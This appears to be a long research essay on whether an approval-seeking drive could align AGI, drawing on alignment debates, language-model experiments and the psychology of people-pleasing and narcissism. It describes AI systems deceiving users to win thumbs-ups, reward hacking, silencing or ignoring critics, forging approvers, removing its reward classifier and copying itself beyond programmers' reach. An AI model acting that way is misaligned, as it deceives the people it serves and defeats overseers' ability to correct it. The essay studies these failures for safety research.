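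The optimist and the pessimist also consider debate, in which AGIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Byrnes usually objects that ruthless debaters would rather escape than follow the rules, and the optimist thinks debaters that are eager to please might behave better. But the pessimist points out that an AGI that wants its listener to feel understood and helped isn't trying to win the debate, so it might not expose its opponent's mistakes if doing so would upset the listener.

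### Hibbard's happy humans and Yudkowsky's smiling faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as a permanent source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they weren't.

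Five years later, Yudkowsky quoted the proposal in a draft book chapter as an example of what not to do. He asked whether a powerful enough machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared the mistake to one in a story about an army program that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

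Hibbard (2006) objected in a public email that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that it would certainly not mistake a molecular smiley for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

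Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from putting them in the categories you want. Suppose a machine learns from three human smiles, labelled good, and some dogs, cats and boats, labelled bad. "Human smiles are good" fits every example, and so does "anything smile-shaped is good". The machine may later be able to distinguish a smiley face from a human face, but nothing in its training determines which label to give the smiley face, and more intelligence wouldn't supply that information.

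Programmers could label some smileys as bad, but Yudkowsky (2006) argued in an earlier email that they wouldn't get the chance to correct the machine when it mattered. A young machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody would tell it not to. By the time it could make them, the programmers' frowns would count for little against a galaxy of tiny smiles.

Hibbard had already changed his design in 2004. One part of the new machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when those people agreed with its judgements. Another part would learn how to make them happy. Yudkowsky thought this did not solve the problem, because the machine might instead build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard gave up the idea of permanent, built-in recognition, though he wasn't sure it would necessarily end badly.

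Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone can't choose between two rules that fit the same examples. Hibbard also had a point, since programmers could rule out smiley faces with more varied examples, and Yudkowsky's scenario only works if they miss such an odd mistake. But even if Hibbard had won the argument, his machine might have manipulated people, because it could recognise genuine human happiness and still produce it with drugs.

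In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposes an agent that would score possible futures by the values of people today, so it would gain nothing by making future people easier to please. It would get the scores by showing its models of today's people a detailed simulation of each future and having them rate it from 0 to 1. Hibbard adds that the agent must regularly relearn people's values, because nobody would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world.

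### Silver and Sutton's rewards from experience

The idea of rewarding machines for human happiness returned in 2025 with much more prominent backers: David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI can't go far beyond human abilities by imitating human data, and that future agents will learn mainly from the results of their actions.

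They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone sees its effects. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, the agent would ask someone who ate a cake whether it tasted good, rather than asking a cook to judge the recipe. Other possible signals include exam results, heart rate, likes, pleasure and pain.

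No single signal would serve every purpose, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination would then change according to how satisfied the user was. In the old example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before it did so. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment and that more safety research is needed. On a podcast, Silver suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being could adjust its reward in response to people's "distress signals and their happiness signals".

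Byrnes agrees that the most powerful future AIs will learn mainly from experience, but thinks this plan would make them dangerous. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that the fitness agent could get its reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise forever. If the reward depends on human feedback, the agent can force people to give good feedback. If it depends on signs of distress, the agent can alter people so they show fewer.

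Letting users adjust the combination doesn't reassure him. If there are 100 signals to combine and every combination rewards something dangerous, he says, the user is choosing a spot in a "100-dimensional snake pit". He also doubts that people could correct the reward gradually. At present, programmers who dislike what an agent does can switch it off and change its reward. But a good planner would plan around this, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. It might behave well until it had copied itself somewhere its programmers couldn't reach.

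Byrnes has shown that these rewards would favour manipulation, but an agent doesn't always learn to want exactly what its reward function favours. Byrnes allows that errors in learning could cancel out errors in the reward, but sees no reason to expect it. Silver and Sutton's design is still better than a fixed reward as long as people are free to object and the agent can't stop them. However, Silver and Sutton don't explain how to keep people free to object once the agent could gain by silencing them.

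### What language models learned from their users

Experiments with language models have tested a small part of the argument. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get more thumbs-ups and fewer thumbs-downs from users played by other language models. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations tested. Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of this training and then got worse.

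In one situation, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even their most extreme views. When users were considering trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, because those who went ahead had a good time and gave better feedback later. Williams and colleagues admit that this last situation was unrealistic.

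They also used simulated therapy sessions to see what would happen if most users gave sensible feedback. A few users rewarded the model for encouraging their drug use or violence, and their background information hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who talked to a few dozen ordinary users could easily have missed this.

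Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues also gave trained models a private space to write down their reasoning. Some of this reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever the training had rewarded, suggesting that a model can learn to manipulate people without planning to.

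Real people make similar mistakes when they give feedback. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human ratings and gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 points for programming problems.

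In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too sycophantic, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is the kind of signal that Williams and colleagues warned about, although the result was mostly flattery rather than targeted harm. The MONA experiments, published the same year, were more encouraging, because rewarding only the current step prevented some schemes that took several steps.

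These results support the claim that manipulation can be easier than honest work, at least when approvers are gullible or hurried. They also suggest that an aversion to manipulation may not last. The Llama model had one from its safety training, but a few rounds of thumbs-up feedback weakened it. Nobody has built an AGI with an approval drive, but one might keep its aversion because imagining an approver's disgust would continue to penalise dishonest plans, whereas nothing in the Llama experiment kept rewarding the model for honesty.

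### Whether other desires can restrain it

Byrnes's optimist accepts that an approval drive would produce some desire for future admiration, but expects pride to restrain it, because someone who wants to look good to a cartoon character has no real person to brainwash. The pessimist replies that some people write stories in which a favourite character meets and compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon. Writing such stories is also harmless, but an AGI that learned to imagine more flattering approvers would lose much of the protection that pride provides.

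A commenter on the *Notes* suggested restraining the AGI differently, by making it so risk-averse that it would prefer a small, guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied that the same preference could make it a sycophant. Suppose a company asks an AGI how to stop a rival's rogue AI, and nobody can test the advice beforehand. The AGI could rebel, give pleasing but useless advice for a guaranteed $500, or give honest advice that the company might reject.

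Suppose the AGI values taking over at 1, getting the $500 and stopping the rogue AI at 0.9, getting only the $500 at 0.6, and getting nothing at 0. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5, so the AGI won't rebel. But the pleasing advice is worth 0.6, while honest advice is worth 0.9 multiplied by the chance that the company accepts it and it works. The AGI will be honest only if that chance is greater than two-thirds. The company could delay payment until it saw the results, but if the advice failed, the rogue AI might leave no one able to withhold the money.

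Pride might also fail slowly. The pessimist worries that an AGI with sympathy would nudge social norms towards drugged bliss, and this worry applies equally to approval. An AGI that wanted admiration might keep its flattery within what people found acceptable, while the flattery gradually changed what they found acceptable. The optimist again replies that a proud AGI would notice the shift and object.

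The pessimist answers that the AGI might manipulate people without doing so consciously. Human culture has changed a great deal as people followed local incentives, with hardly anyone planning where it would go. The optimist thinks this comparison is misleading, because nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AGI could see where things were heading.

The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency. The optimist had argued that pride is safe because it isn't aimed at outcomes, but now relies on it to make an AGI protect the distant future. The optimist replies that an approval drive was always going to produce both desires about how to behave and desires about outcomes. An AGI could see its life as a story in which it behaves decently today and also leaves people with a good future. The pessimist objects that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that the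 AGI may not give the future enough weight. The optimist concedes that nothing guarantees it will.

Ordinary people don't force others into machines that simulate a happy life, and the optimist takes this as evidence that sympathy needn't overpower everything else. The pessimist accepts this in the short run but thinks that in the long run humanity, too, will drift towards whatever triggers its rewards most easily.

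Byrnes still considers this a risk in practice rather than a fatal flaw, and expects the AGI to use foresight to protect the values it cares about. That seems reasonable as long as the AGI judges changes by the values it started with. Suppose people's tolerance for flattery from machines is now 10 out of 100, and an AGI's behaviour raises it by one point a year. If the AGI imagines what today's Hugh would think of a tolerance of 60, that imagined Hugh will probably be appalled. But if it keeps updating its imagined Hugh to match the real one, as Byrnes prefers, Hugh will approve of each year's one-point rise until, after fifty years, tolerance reaches 60.

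## Choosing, creating and redefining whose approval counts

An agent that wants approval can also leave Hugh as he is and seek it elsewhere. People do this, usually without planning to, when they drift from critical friends towards admiring ones. An AGI would have more options because it could choose its companions from billions of people or create new ones.

### Whose opinion matters

In Byrnes's theory, people mostly crave the approval of those who seem friendly and important to them, which is why teenagers copy older teenagers and ignore adults. Byrnes's nine-year-old constantly tried to impress his parents, but hardly cared that a four-year-old who often visited idolised him.

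*Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests that some of our sense of who is important may be innate, such as a reaction to tall people, who could win a fight. We also learn who is important by discovering who can affect our lives. If an AGI learned this the same way, human approval would matter less to it as it became more powerful and fewer people could affect it, unless the programmers set people's importance some other way.

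Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a narrower kind of selectivity in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). He used the word "imprimer" for someone to whom a child is attached. In his example, a girl called Carol wants to fill a cup with mud. The mud slips through her fork, so she tries a spoon. Failure teaches her a better method but doesn't change her goal. If a stranger scolds her, she runs away frightened but may still want to play with mud. If her mother, an imprimer, scolds her, she feels ashamed and begins to doubt that the goal was worth having. Her mother's praise would make the goal seem more worthwhile.

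Minsky thought this arrangement protected children. If any stranger could change what a child wanted by praising or scolding her, they could get her to do almost anything. The same argument applies to an AGI that talks to millions of people, since some of them would try to change its goals.

In sociology and social psychology, a person's "reference group" is the group whose standards they adopt. It may not be the people around them. Theodore Newcomb studied this in the 1930s at Bennington, an American women's college where most students came from conservative families and most teachers were liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Those who stayed conservative often still looked to their families for guidance. Robert Merton later pointed out that people also adopt the values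 of groups they hope to join.

Minsky's imprimers are few and come early in life, while reference groups can change when someone moves to a new college. An AGI's designers might prefer Minsky's version because it is harder to exploit, but then much would depend on who the imprimers were.

### Four ways to get the same reward

A weighted sum illustrates what this selectivity could do to an agent's incentives:

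reward = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … , with one term for each approver

Here a is how much an approver seems to approve of the agent, from −5 to 5. The weight w combines how friendly and important that approver feels to the agent with how much attention the agent pays them. Byrnes has not proposed this formula. His circuit responds to one person at a time, so the sum is best read as a total over a day.

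Suppose an AGI works for a town. Dana, the engineer, has a weight of 3 and thinks its reports are careless, so her approval is −2. Omar, the press officer, has a weight of 1 and likes everything it writes, so his approval is 4. The total is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 4 = −2. The AGI could raise it to 10 in any of these ways:

| What the AGI does | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Writes careful reports, so Dana's approval rises to 2 | 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 | 10 |
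| Comes to see Omar as important and Dana as minor, swapping their weights | 1 × (−2) + 3 × 4 | 10 |
| Finds three more people like Omar | −2 + 3 × (1 × 4) | 10 |
| Creates 24 software admirers, each with a weight of 0.1 and an approval of 5 | −2 + 24 × (0.1 × 5) | 10 |

Only the careful reports help the town. Creating admirers also has no natural limit, since a thousand of them would bring the total to 498.

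Programmers could try to remove that advantage by rewarding the average approval, weighted by importance, instead of the sum. Careful reports would then earn 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. But dropping Dana would earn 4, because only Omar would be left, and adding a thousand software admirers would bring the average to about 4.8. Using an average keeps the reward from growing without limit, but it makes getting rid of critics even more rewarding.

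### How disapproval fails to register

*Social drives 1* lists five ways people can fail to feel sympathy for someone who is suffering. Byrnes later applied the same list to disapproval. Each of the five would let the AGI escape some or all of the −6 it gets from Dana.

The simplest way to avoid disapproval is not to pay attention to it. The AGI could leave Dana's messages until last, or find reasons not to open them. Byrnes thinks that people whose friends disapprove of their interests tend to stop mentioning those interests, and may eventually lose touch with the friends and make new ones.

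The AGI could also pay attention to what Dana wrote without feeling that a person wrote it. A complaint in row 4,112 of a spreadsheet might not trigger the person signal the way a face or voice would. Some evidence suggests that people do something like this when it suits them. University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes research in which people saw a stigmatised person as less human if they expected empathising to exhaust them. The effect disappeared when the researchers suggested that empathising would be inspiring and rewarding. The research concerned sympathy, but seeing a critic as less human would blunt their disapproval in the same way.

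If the AGI came to see Dana as an enemy and her weight changed from 3 to −1, her approval of −2 would contribute +2, so the AGI would be rewarded for annoying her. Fixing the friend-or-enemy dial at "friend", as Byrnes suggests, would prevent this way of escaping her disapproval but none of the others.

If the AGI decided that Dana was unimportant, her criticism would still lower its reward, but by less. With a weight of 0.5, her criticism would lower it by only 1.

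Finally, the AGI could misread Dana. For example, it might conclude that she was tired, or that she criticised its reports because she took them seriously. If it read her −2 as a +1, its reward would be 3 higher even though she was still unhappy with its work.

All five are rewarding because they bring relief, and learning strengthens whatever a person was thinking or doing just before the relief came. They also work quickly: putting Dana out of mind gains the AGI 6 at once, while winning her over with better reports might take weeks. All five can arise from just a habit of turning towards thoughts that feel better, without deliberate self-deception.

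Byrnes asks why people ever look at suffering they could ignore, and some of his answers also apply to criticism. Anxiety can hold people's attention against their will, which may be why they keep remembering an insult at night. People can also take pride in accepting criticism well, as they do in being compassionate. And most people have a boss or a spouse who won't let them ignore complaints for long, while a powerful AGI might have nobody who could do this.

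### Why the powerful attract flatterers

Byrnes gives two reasons why powerful people end up among flatterers. The first is that they can choose their company, and they enjoy being around people who approve of them. The second is that the people they choose also have an approval drive, which responds most strongly to important people, so even someone who arrived with independent views may become a flatterer. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but says that the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt a strong pull to please them.

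Suppose telling her boss an unwelcome truth would give an adviser 2 points of pride but lower the boss's approval of her by 1. If she gives the boss's approval a weight of 1, speaking up is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If she gives it a weight of 5, speaking up is worth 2 − 5 = −3, and she keeps quiet, though she may be as honest as ever with everyone else.

Neither the boss nor an AGI would have to want flattery for this to happen. An AGI might start by dividing its time equally between critics and admirers. If it found critics less pleasant to talk to, and each week spent 5% less time with them than the week before and gave that time to admirers, critics would get about 3.5% of its time after a year, although it never decided to avoid them.

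An AGI with an approval drive might flatter the executives of the company that built it, because they seemed most important. Later, if people depended on it for money or medical treatment, they would have reason to flatter it. It might be clever enough to recognise insincere praise, but it would get more reward if it didn't examine the praise too closely.

### Admirers made to order

Software admirers would have to feel like somebody to an AGI before their approval could count. Human social instincts readily respond to things that aren't people. Byrnes thinks that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, sympathized with something that didn't warrant it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he also speculates that until around 1300–800 BC, adults in the Near East generally saw realistic images as alive. Mesopotamians fed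 and dressed their statues, and took them to visit other statues.

An AGI might build artificial companions to admire it, and its detectors for faces and voices might respond to theirs too. It might enjoy their praise less because it had arranged it, as people usually do. But the companions could admire it without pretending, and knowing their origin might not cancel the AGI's gut reaction to a delighted face.

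An AGI might not even have to build anything to change whose approval it seeks. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, one person reported replacing their imagined approver with a fictional character type of their own choosing, and then feeling proud of acting in their own interest. This is weak evidence about people in general, but an AGI's designers would want to prevent exactly this kind of change. Byrnes notes that the drive can reinforce itself in this way, because the approval we seek shapes what we want to be, which affects whom we admire. He expects this to lock in people's desires only mildly.

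An AGI is more likely to seek approval from other AIs than from an audience it invents, because it would probably work with many AIs. A commenter on *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* asked what would happen if an AI came to seek the approval of a collective of AIs, whose values then drifted. An AGI could come to seek other AIs' approval just because it has more contact with them than with people. If it exchanged 10,000 messages a day with other AIs and ten with people, each human reaction would need a thousand times the weight of an AI's for people to have as much influence overall.

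An advantage of AI approvers is that they would be harder to fool. Two AGIs of similar ability could catch each other cheating, much as people do, and this might keep them honest with each other. But it would not help people unless the AIs also cared how they treated people, because a group of AIs could enforce strict honesty among its members and think no worse of one that lied to a human.

### What an audience does to the performer

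The audience an agent tries to please matters partly because it changes the agent. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this on Twitter, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, then checked whether users expressed more outrage after their earlier outrage had earned more likes and shares than usual.

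The effect was small. Someone whose tweets usually got five likes and shares, but got ten for an outraged one, would be expected to express about 2–3% more outrage the next day. News events could have raised both the outrage and the likes, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments on a simulated version of the site, with 240 participants in total. In these experiments too, people expressed more outrage when it brought them more approval.

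Users also matched the amount of outrage that was normal in their network. Where outrage was already common, likes made less difference to what they wrote. This may help explain why, as Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* reports, mostly political moderates learned to express more outrage over time. People in more extreme networks could see what was expected without waiting for likes.

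None of this shows that users became angrier. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* found that observers judged Twitter users to be more outraged than the users themselves reported just after posting. An audience can therefore change what someone expresses more than what they feel. This distinction might matter less for an AGI, because its actions affect people whatever it may feel.

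In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to please an audience and measured what else changed. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaigning for real political candidates, and posting about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, voters or social media users with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. The model then learned to write more like the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

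After the second version of the training, the models' messages beat those of the untrained model in up to 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The smallest gain was for Qwen's sales pitches, which won 50.5%. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after this training.

| Type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
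|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article reported at least 78.

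The exception shows that pleasing an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful. Simulated users preferred the trained Llama's posts to the untrained model's in 52.4% of comparisons, yet the trained model's posts contained less disinformation. Most of the other increases were small in absolute terms. For example, El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,000 to 48.

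The audiences were also simulated, so real people might have reacted differently. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. They didn't run the same check on voters or social media users.

The models in these experiments couldn't choose their audience. An AGI that could choose would probably move towards people who liked its current behaviour, learn to behave more as they preferred, and then find its old critics even less appealing. Brady and colleagues studied Twitter users, who have some of this freedom because they choose whom to follow. But the study measured the effect of feedback, not how much of the change came from users changing whom they followed.

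### Fixing the approver in code

Byrnes suggests that programmers could decide whom an AGI admires. When the AGI dealt with someone they had chosen, a video classifier would recognise that person and signal the reward function to treat them as an important friend. Byrnes points out that parents have no such control, even when their teenagers come to admire terrible people.

In the town example, the programmers might fix Dana's weight at 3, Omar's at 1 and everyone else's at 0. The AGI would then gain no reward from finding more people like Omar, building admirers or deciding that Dana was unimportant. This would rule out several easy ways of escaping criticism, but it would leave serious gaps, because the AGI could still ignore, misread or deceive Dana, or alter her mind.

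The classifier can only recognise how Dana looks and sounds, so a convincing AGI-generated video of her smiling might trigger the reward. The programmers could instead base the reward on what the AGI believes about the real Dana, so that a video it knew to be fake would produce little reward. They would then need to read its beliefs correctly, which is much harder than recognising a face.

The AGI might also remove the classifier or build a successor without one. Byrnes mentions this in a footnote, saying he thinks all his proposed plans would survive self-modification if they worked at all, but that he hasn't thought about it very carefully.

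His argument is plausible if the AGI has come to care about Dana's approval in particular. If it considered replacing her, it would judge the plan by what she would think of it now, and she would presumably object. But if it has come to care about feeling approved of, no matter who approves, replacing Dana with someone easier to please is an obvious improvement. The same classifier and rewards could produce either desire.

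The openness to change that Byrnes sees in the human drive also creates a tension. An AGI that was equally open to change might let its programmers correct it, but it might also outgrow Dana, especially if she thought good students should outgrow their teachers.

The desire-first route to honesty creates another difficulty, because the AGI has to be free to find truthful people for itself to admire, perhaps in books. A classifier that let it admire only Dana and Omar would prevent this. Programmers could fix whose live reactions count and let the AGI admire anyone it reads about, but then it would again be choosing some of its own approvers.

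Even approvers who never changed would sometimes disagree. Suppose Dana wants the town to raise its flood wall and Omar doesn't. Each will approve of the AGI by 4 if it takes their side and by −4 if it doesn't, and Dana's approval has a weight of 3 while Omar's has a weight of 1. The AGI earns 3 × 4 − 1 × 4 = 8 if it publicly recommends raising the wall, and −8 if it recommends against it. But if it tells each of them in private what they want to hear, it earns 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 16. The sociologist Erving Goffman observed that people do a milder version of this when they keep their audiences apart so that nobody sees them play two incompatible parts.

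If the town required the AGI to give all its advice in public, the AGI might become vague, since advice that Dana and Omar could each read as agreement would please both of them. If it had to give one clear answer, Dana would win because the programmers gave her approval a weight of 3 and Omar's a weight of 1. The town could instead let the AGI act only when every approver agreed, but then Omar could block the wall by himself. Seeking the approval of an imagined judge with no stake, like Smith's impartial spectator, would avoid the quarrel, but only by overruling at least one of the people whose approval the AGI was supposed to want.

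## Narcissism, people-pleasing and differences in the need for approval

A programmer who gave an AGI a drive for approval would have to decide how strong to make it. People vary widely in how strong this drive is. Some can't enjoy hosting a party if one guest seems unfriendly, while others aren't bothered even if every guest despises them. Comparing such people gives some idea of what changes when the drive is stronger or weaker, or when someone craves status instead of affection.

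### Measuring the need for approval

The psychologists Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published the best-known early measure of the need for approval in 1960. Their questionnaire has 33 true-or-false statements, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone." Hardly anyone can honestly claim all the virtues on the list, so Crowne and Marlowe took a high score as a sign that someone wanted approval. In their experiments, high scorers went along with a group's wrong judgements more often and spoke more kindly of a boring task. But some high scorers may be unusually good people, and later researchers argued that the scale measures fear of disapproval more than a wish for praise.

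Sociotropy, a concept from research on depression, is an excessive concern with pleasing others and keeping relationships smooth. One questionnaire measures it with 24 statements like "It is hard for me to say no to other people's requests." *People-Pleasing Through Eating* (Exline, Zell and colleagues, 2012) says that people with high scores are easily persuaded, take conflict badly and have more symptoms of depression.

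In *Contingencies of self-worth* (2001), Jennifer Crocker and Connie Wolfe argued that people base their self-esteem on different things, and asked whether some people's self-esteem depends on nothing at all. A later questionnaire covers seven sources of self-worth: other people's approval, appearance, competition, academic ability, family support, virtue and God's love. The model's main prediction is that successes and failures affect self-esteem most in the areas on which a person bases it (Crocker and Park, 2011). These areas also affect how people spend their time. In *Level of Self-Esteem and Contingencies*, students who based their self-esteem on academic ability reported studying more, while those who based it on their looks spent more time exercising, shopping and partying.

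All these measures rely on what people say about themselves, which the desire for approval can distort. One statement on the approval scale is "I don't care what other people think of me". Someone who craves the approval of people who admire independence has a good reason to agree with it.

### How people take a lukewarm review

In *Contingencies of self-worth and responses to negative interpersonal feedback*, Park and Crocker (2007) put 90 students into pairs of strangers to chat about their weekends. One student in each pair then saw ratings that supposedly came from the other, but that the experimenters had written in advance. The ratings were lukewarm: 4 out of 7 for being likeable and friendly, 3 for being interesting, and 2 for poise. The other student saw no ratings.

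Among students who saw the ratings, each standard deviation of greater dependence on approval was associated with self-esteem about 0.35 standard deviations lower. Students who depended little on approval hardly reacted. When Park and Crocker controlled for the other six sources of self-worth, the effect on self-esteem was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on bad moods was still significant.

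Mark Leary and colleagues found in 2003 that rejection hurt even people who claimed not to care what others thought. This may be compatible with Park and Crocker's result, because Leary's participants got their feedback from a group or over a speakerphone, and Park and Crocker accept that harsher treatment might have hurt everyone. Still, people seem to differ in how much a mild snub bothers them.

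The students also ranked five impressions they wanted to make. The more their self-worth depended on approval, the higher they ranked seeming likeable and attractive, and the lower they ranked seeming competent and virtuous. These correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.25 in size), and ranking some impressions higher necessarily pushes others lower. But they fit the worry that an AGI seeking affection would learn to be charming before it learned to be honest.

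Basing self-worth on approval correlated at 0.59 with basing it on appearance, but only at 0.11 with basing it on virtue. A sample of 90 could easily miss a modest link. Even so, how much people need approval seems to be a poor predictor of how much they want to be good, as Adam Smith's distinction between the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness would suggest.

### Eating to please

Exline and colleagues tested whether people-pleasers would eat to make someone else comfortable. They reasoned that someone eating sweets can feel weak-willed when a companion resists, and that people-pleasers would want to prevent this.

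Each student filled in a sociotropy questionnaire and met a woman posing as another participant. The experimenter offered the woman a bowl of M&M's, then left the room. She took a handful, about five on average, passed the student the bowl and asked, "Would you like some?" Afterwards, the students said whether they thought she had wanted them to take any.

Of the 101 students in the analysis, 38 thought she had wanted them to eat. Among them, sociotropy correlated at 0.47 with the number of sweets they took, and the people-pleasers were also more likely to say they had tried to match her and put her at ease. Among the other 63, most of whom thought she didn't care, sociotropy was not significantly related to how much they ate. People-pleasers therefore ate more when they believed somebody wanted them to, not because they were greedier in general.

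However, the experiment didn't control that belief. The woman also told some students that she would otherwise eat all the sweets herself, but this didn't change what they thought she wanted. The 38 students may have differed from the rest in some other way.

In a second study, 149 students recalled a time when someone wanted them to overeat or to eat something they were avoiding. Those with higher sociotropy reported giving in more (a correlation of 0.30), and those who gave in more were much less satisfied with what they had eaten (−0.61). In Case Western Reserve University's *Hold extra burgers and fries when people-pleasers arrive*, Exline says that people who overeat to please others tend to regret it. But many of the students' memories were months old, and someone who regrets a meal may remember more pressure than there was.

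### When nobody disagrees

People-pleasing can also hurt the person being pleased. In 1974, the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a family trip to Abilene, Texas, on a very hot afternoon. His father-in-law suggested it, and everyone agreed. After a long, dusty drive and a bad meal, the four of them discovered that none had wanted to go. Even the father-in-law had only suggested it because he thought the others were bored. If any of them had objected, all four would have had a better afternoon.

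An adviser that hates to disagree also makes its agreement almost uninformative. Suppose half of the plans that Dana, the town engineer, draws up are good, and an AGI endorses 95% of the good ones. If it endorses only 20% of the bad ones, its endorsement raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If it endorses 90% of the bad ones to avoid upsetting her, the chance rises only to about 51%. Dana enjoys the praise, but she will stop enjoying it if she finds out that the AGI endorses almost every plan.

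People-pleasers also tend to feel uncomfortable outperforming others. An AGI with the same discomfort might hold back a better plan to avoid outdoing Dana. Park, Crocker and Vohs (2006) argue more generally that trying to prove one's worth can get in the way of good relationships, so it can work against someone who wants to be liked.

### Kinds of narcissism

Narcissists also need an audience, but they want it to find them exceptional. Psychologists distinguish between grandiose and vulnerable narcissism. People high in grandiose narcissism have inflated self-esteem and are arrogant, dominant and often charming at first. People high in vulnerable narcissism are defensive, insecure and afraid of rejection. Everyone has these traits to some degree.

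Narcissistic personality disorder is a lasting pattern of grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy. To diagnose it, a clinician has to find at least five of nine listed features. Most of the research below used questionnaires with students or internet volunteers, so it may not apply to patients.

*Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry* (Back, Küfner and colleagues, 2013) further divides grandiose narcissism into two ways that narcissists protect a grand view of themselves. In admiration, they promote themselves by seeking to be unique, imagining greatness and charming people, and the resulting praise encourages them to continue. In rivalry, they defend themselves by belittling others, seeking to be above them and lashing out, and the resulting conflict seems to confirm that others are hostile to them. The admiration scale includes the statement "I show others how special I am",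 and the rivalry scale includes "I want my rivals to fail."

The two scales have a correlation of 0.43 with each other, but they relate very differently to other traits:

| Correlation with | Admiration | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Agreeableness | −0.04 | −0.42 |
| Anger | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.25 | 0.57 |

A single narcissism score can hide these differences. When the other trait is held constant, self-esteem is on average 0.49 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of admiration and 0.42 lower for each standard deviation of rivalry. Someone one standard deviation above average on both would therefore be expected to have nearly average self-esteem (0.49 − 0.42 = 0.07).

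Back and colleagues also asked 1,085 people how they would react, or had reacted, when a friend or partner treated them badly. People high in rivalry tended towards revenge and were less likely to raise the problem directly, while people high in admiration were more likely to raise it. The rivalry scale includes a statement about being annoyed by criticism, so part of rivalry's link with anger comes from how the scale measures it, but that doesn't explain why rivalry and admiration have opposite links with self-esteem.

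### Whose self-esteem swings

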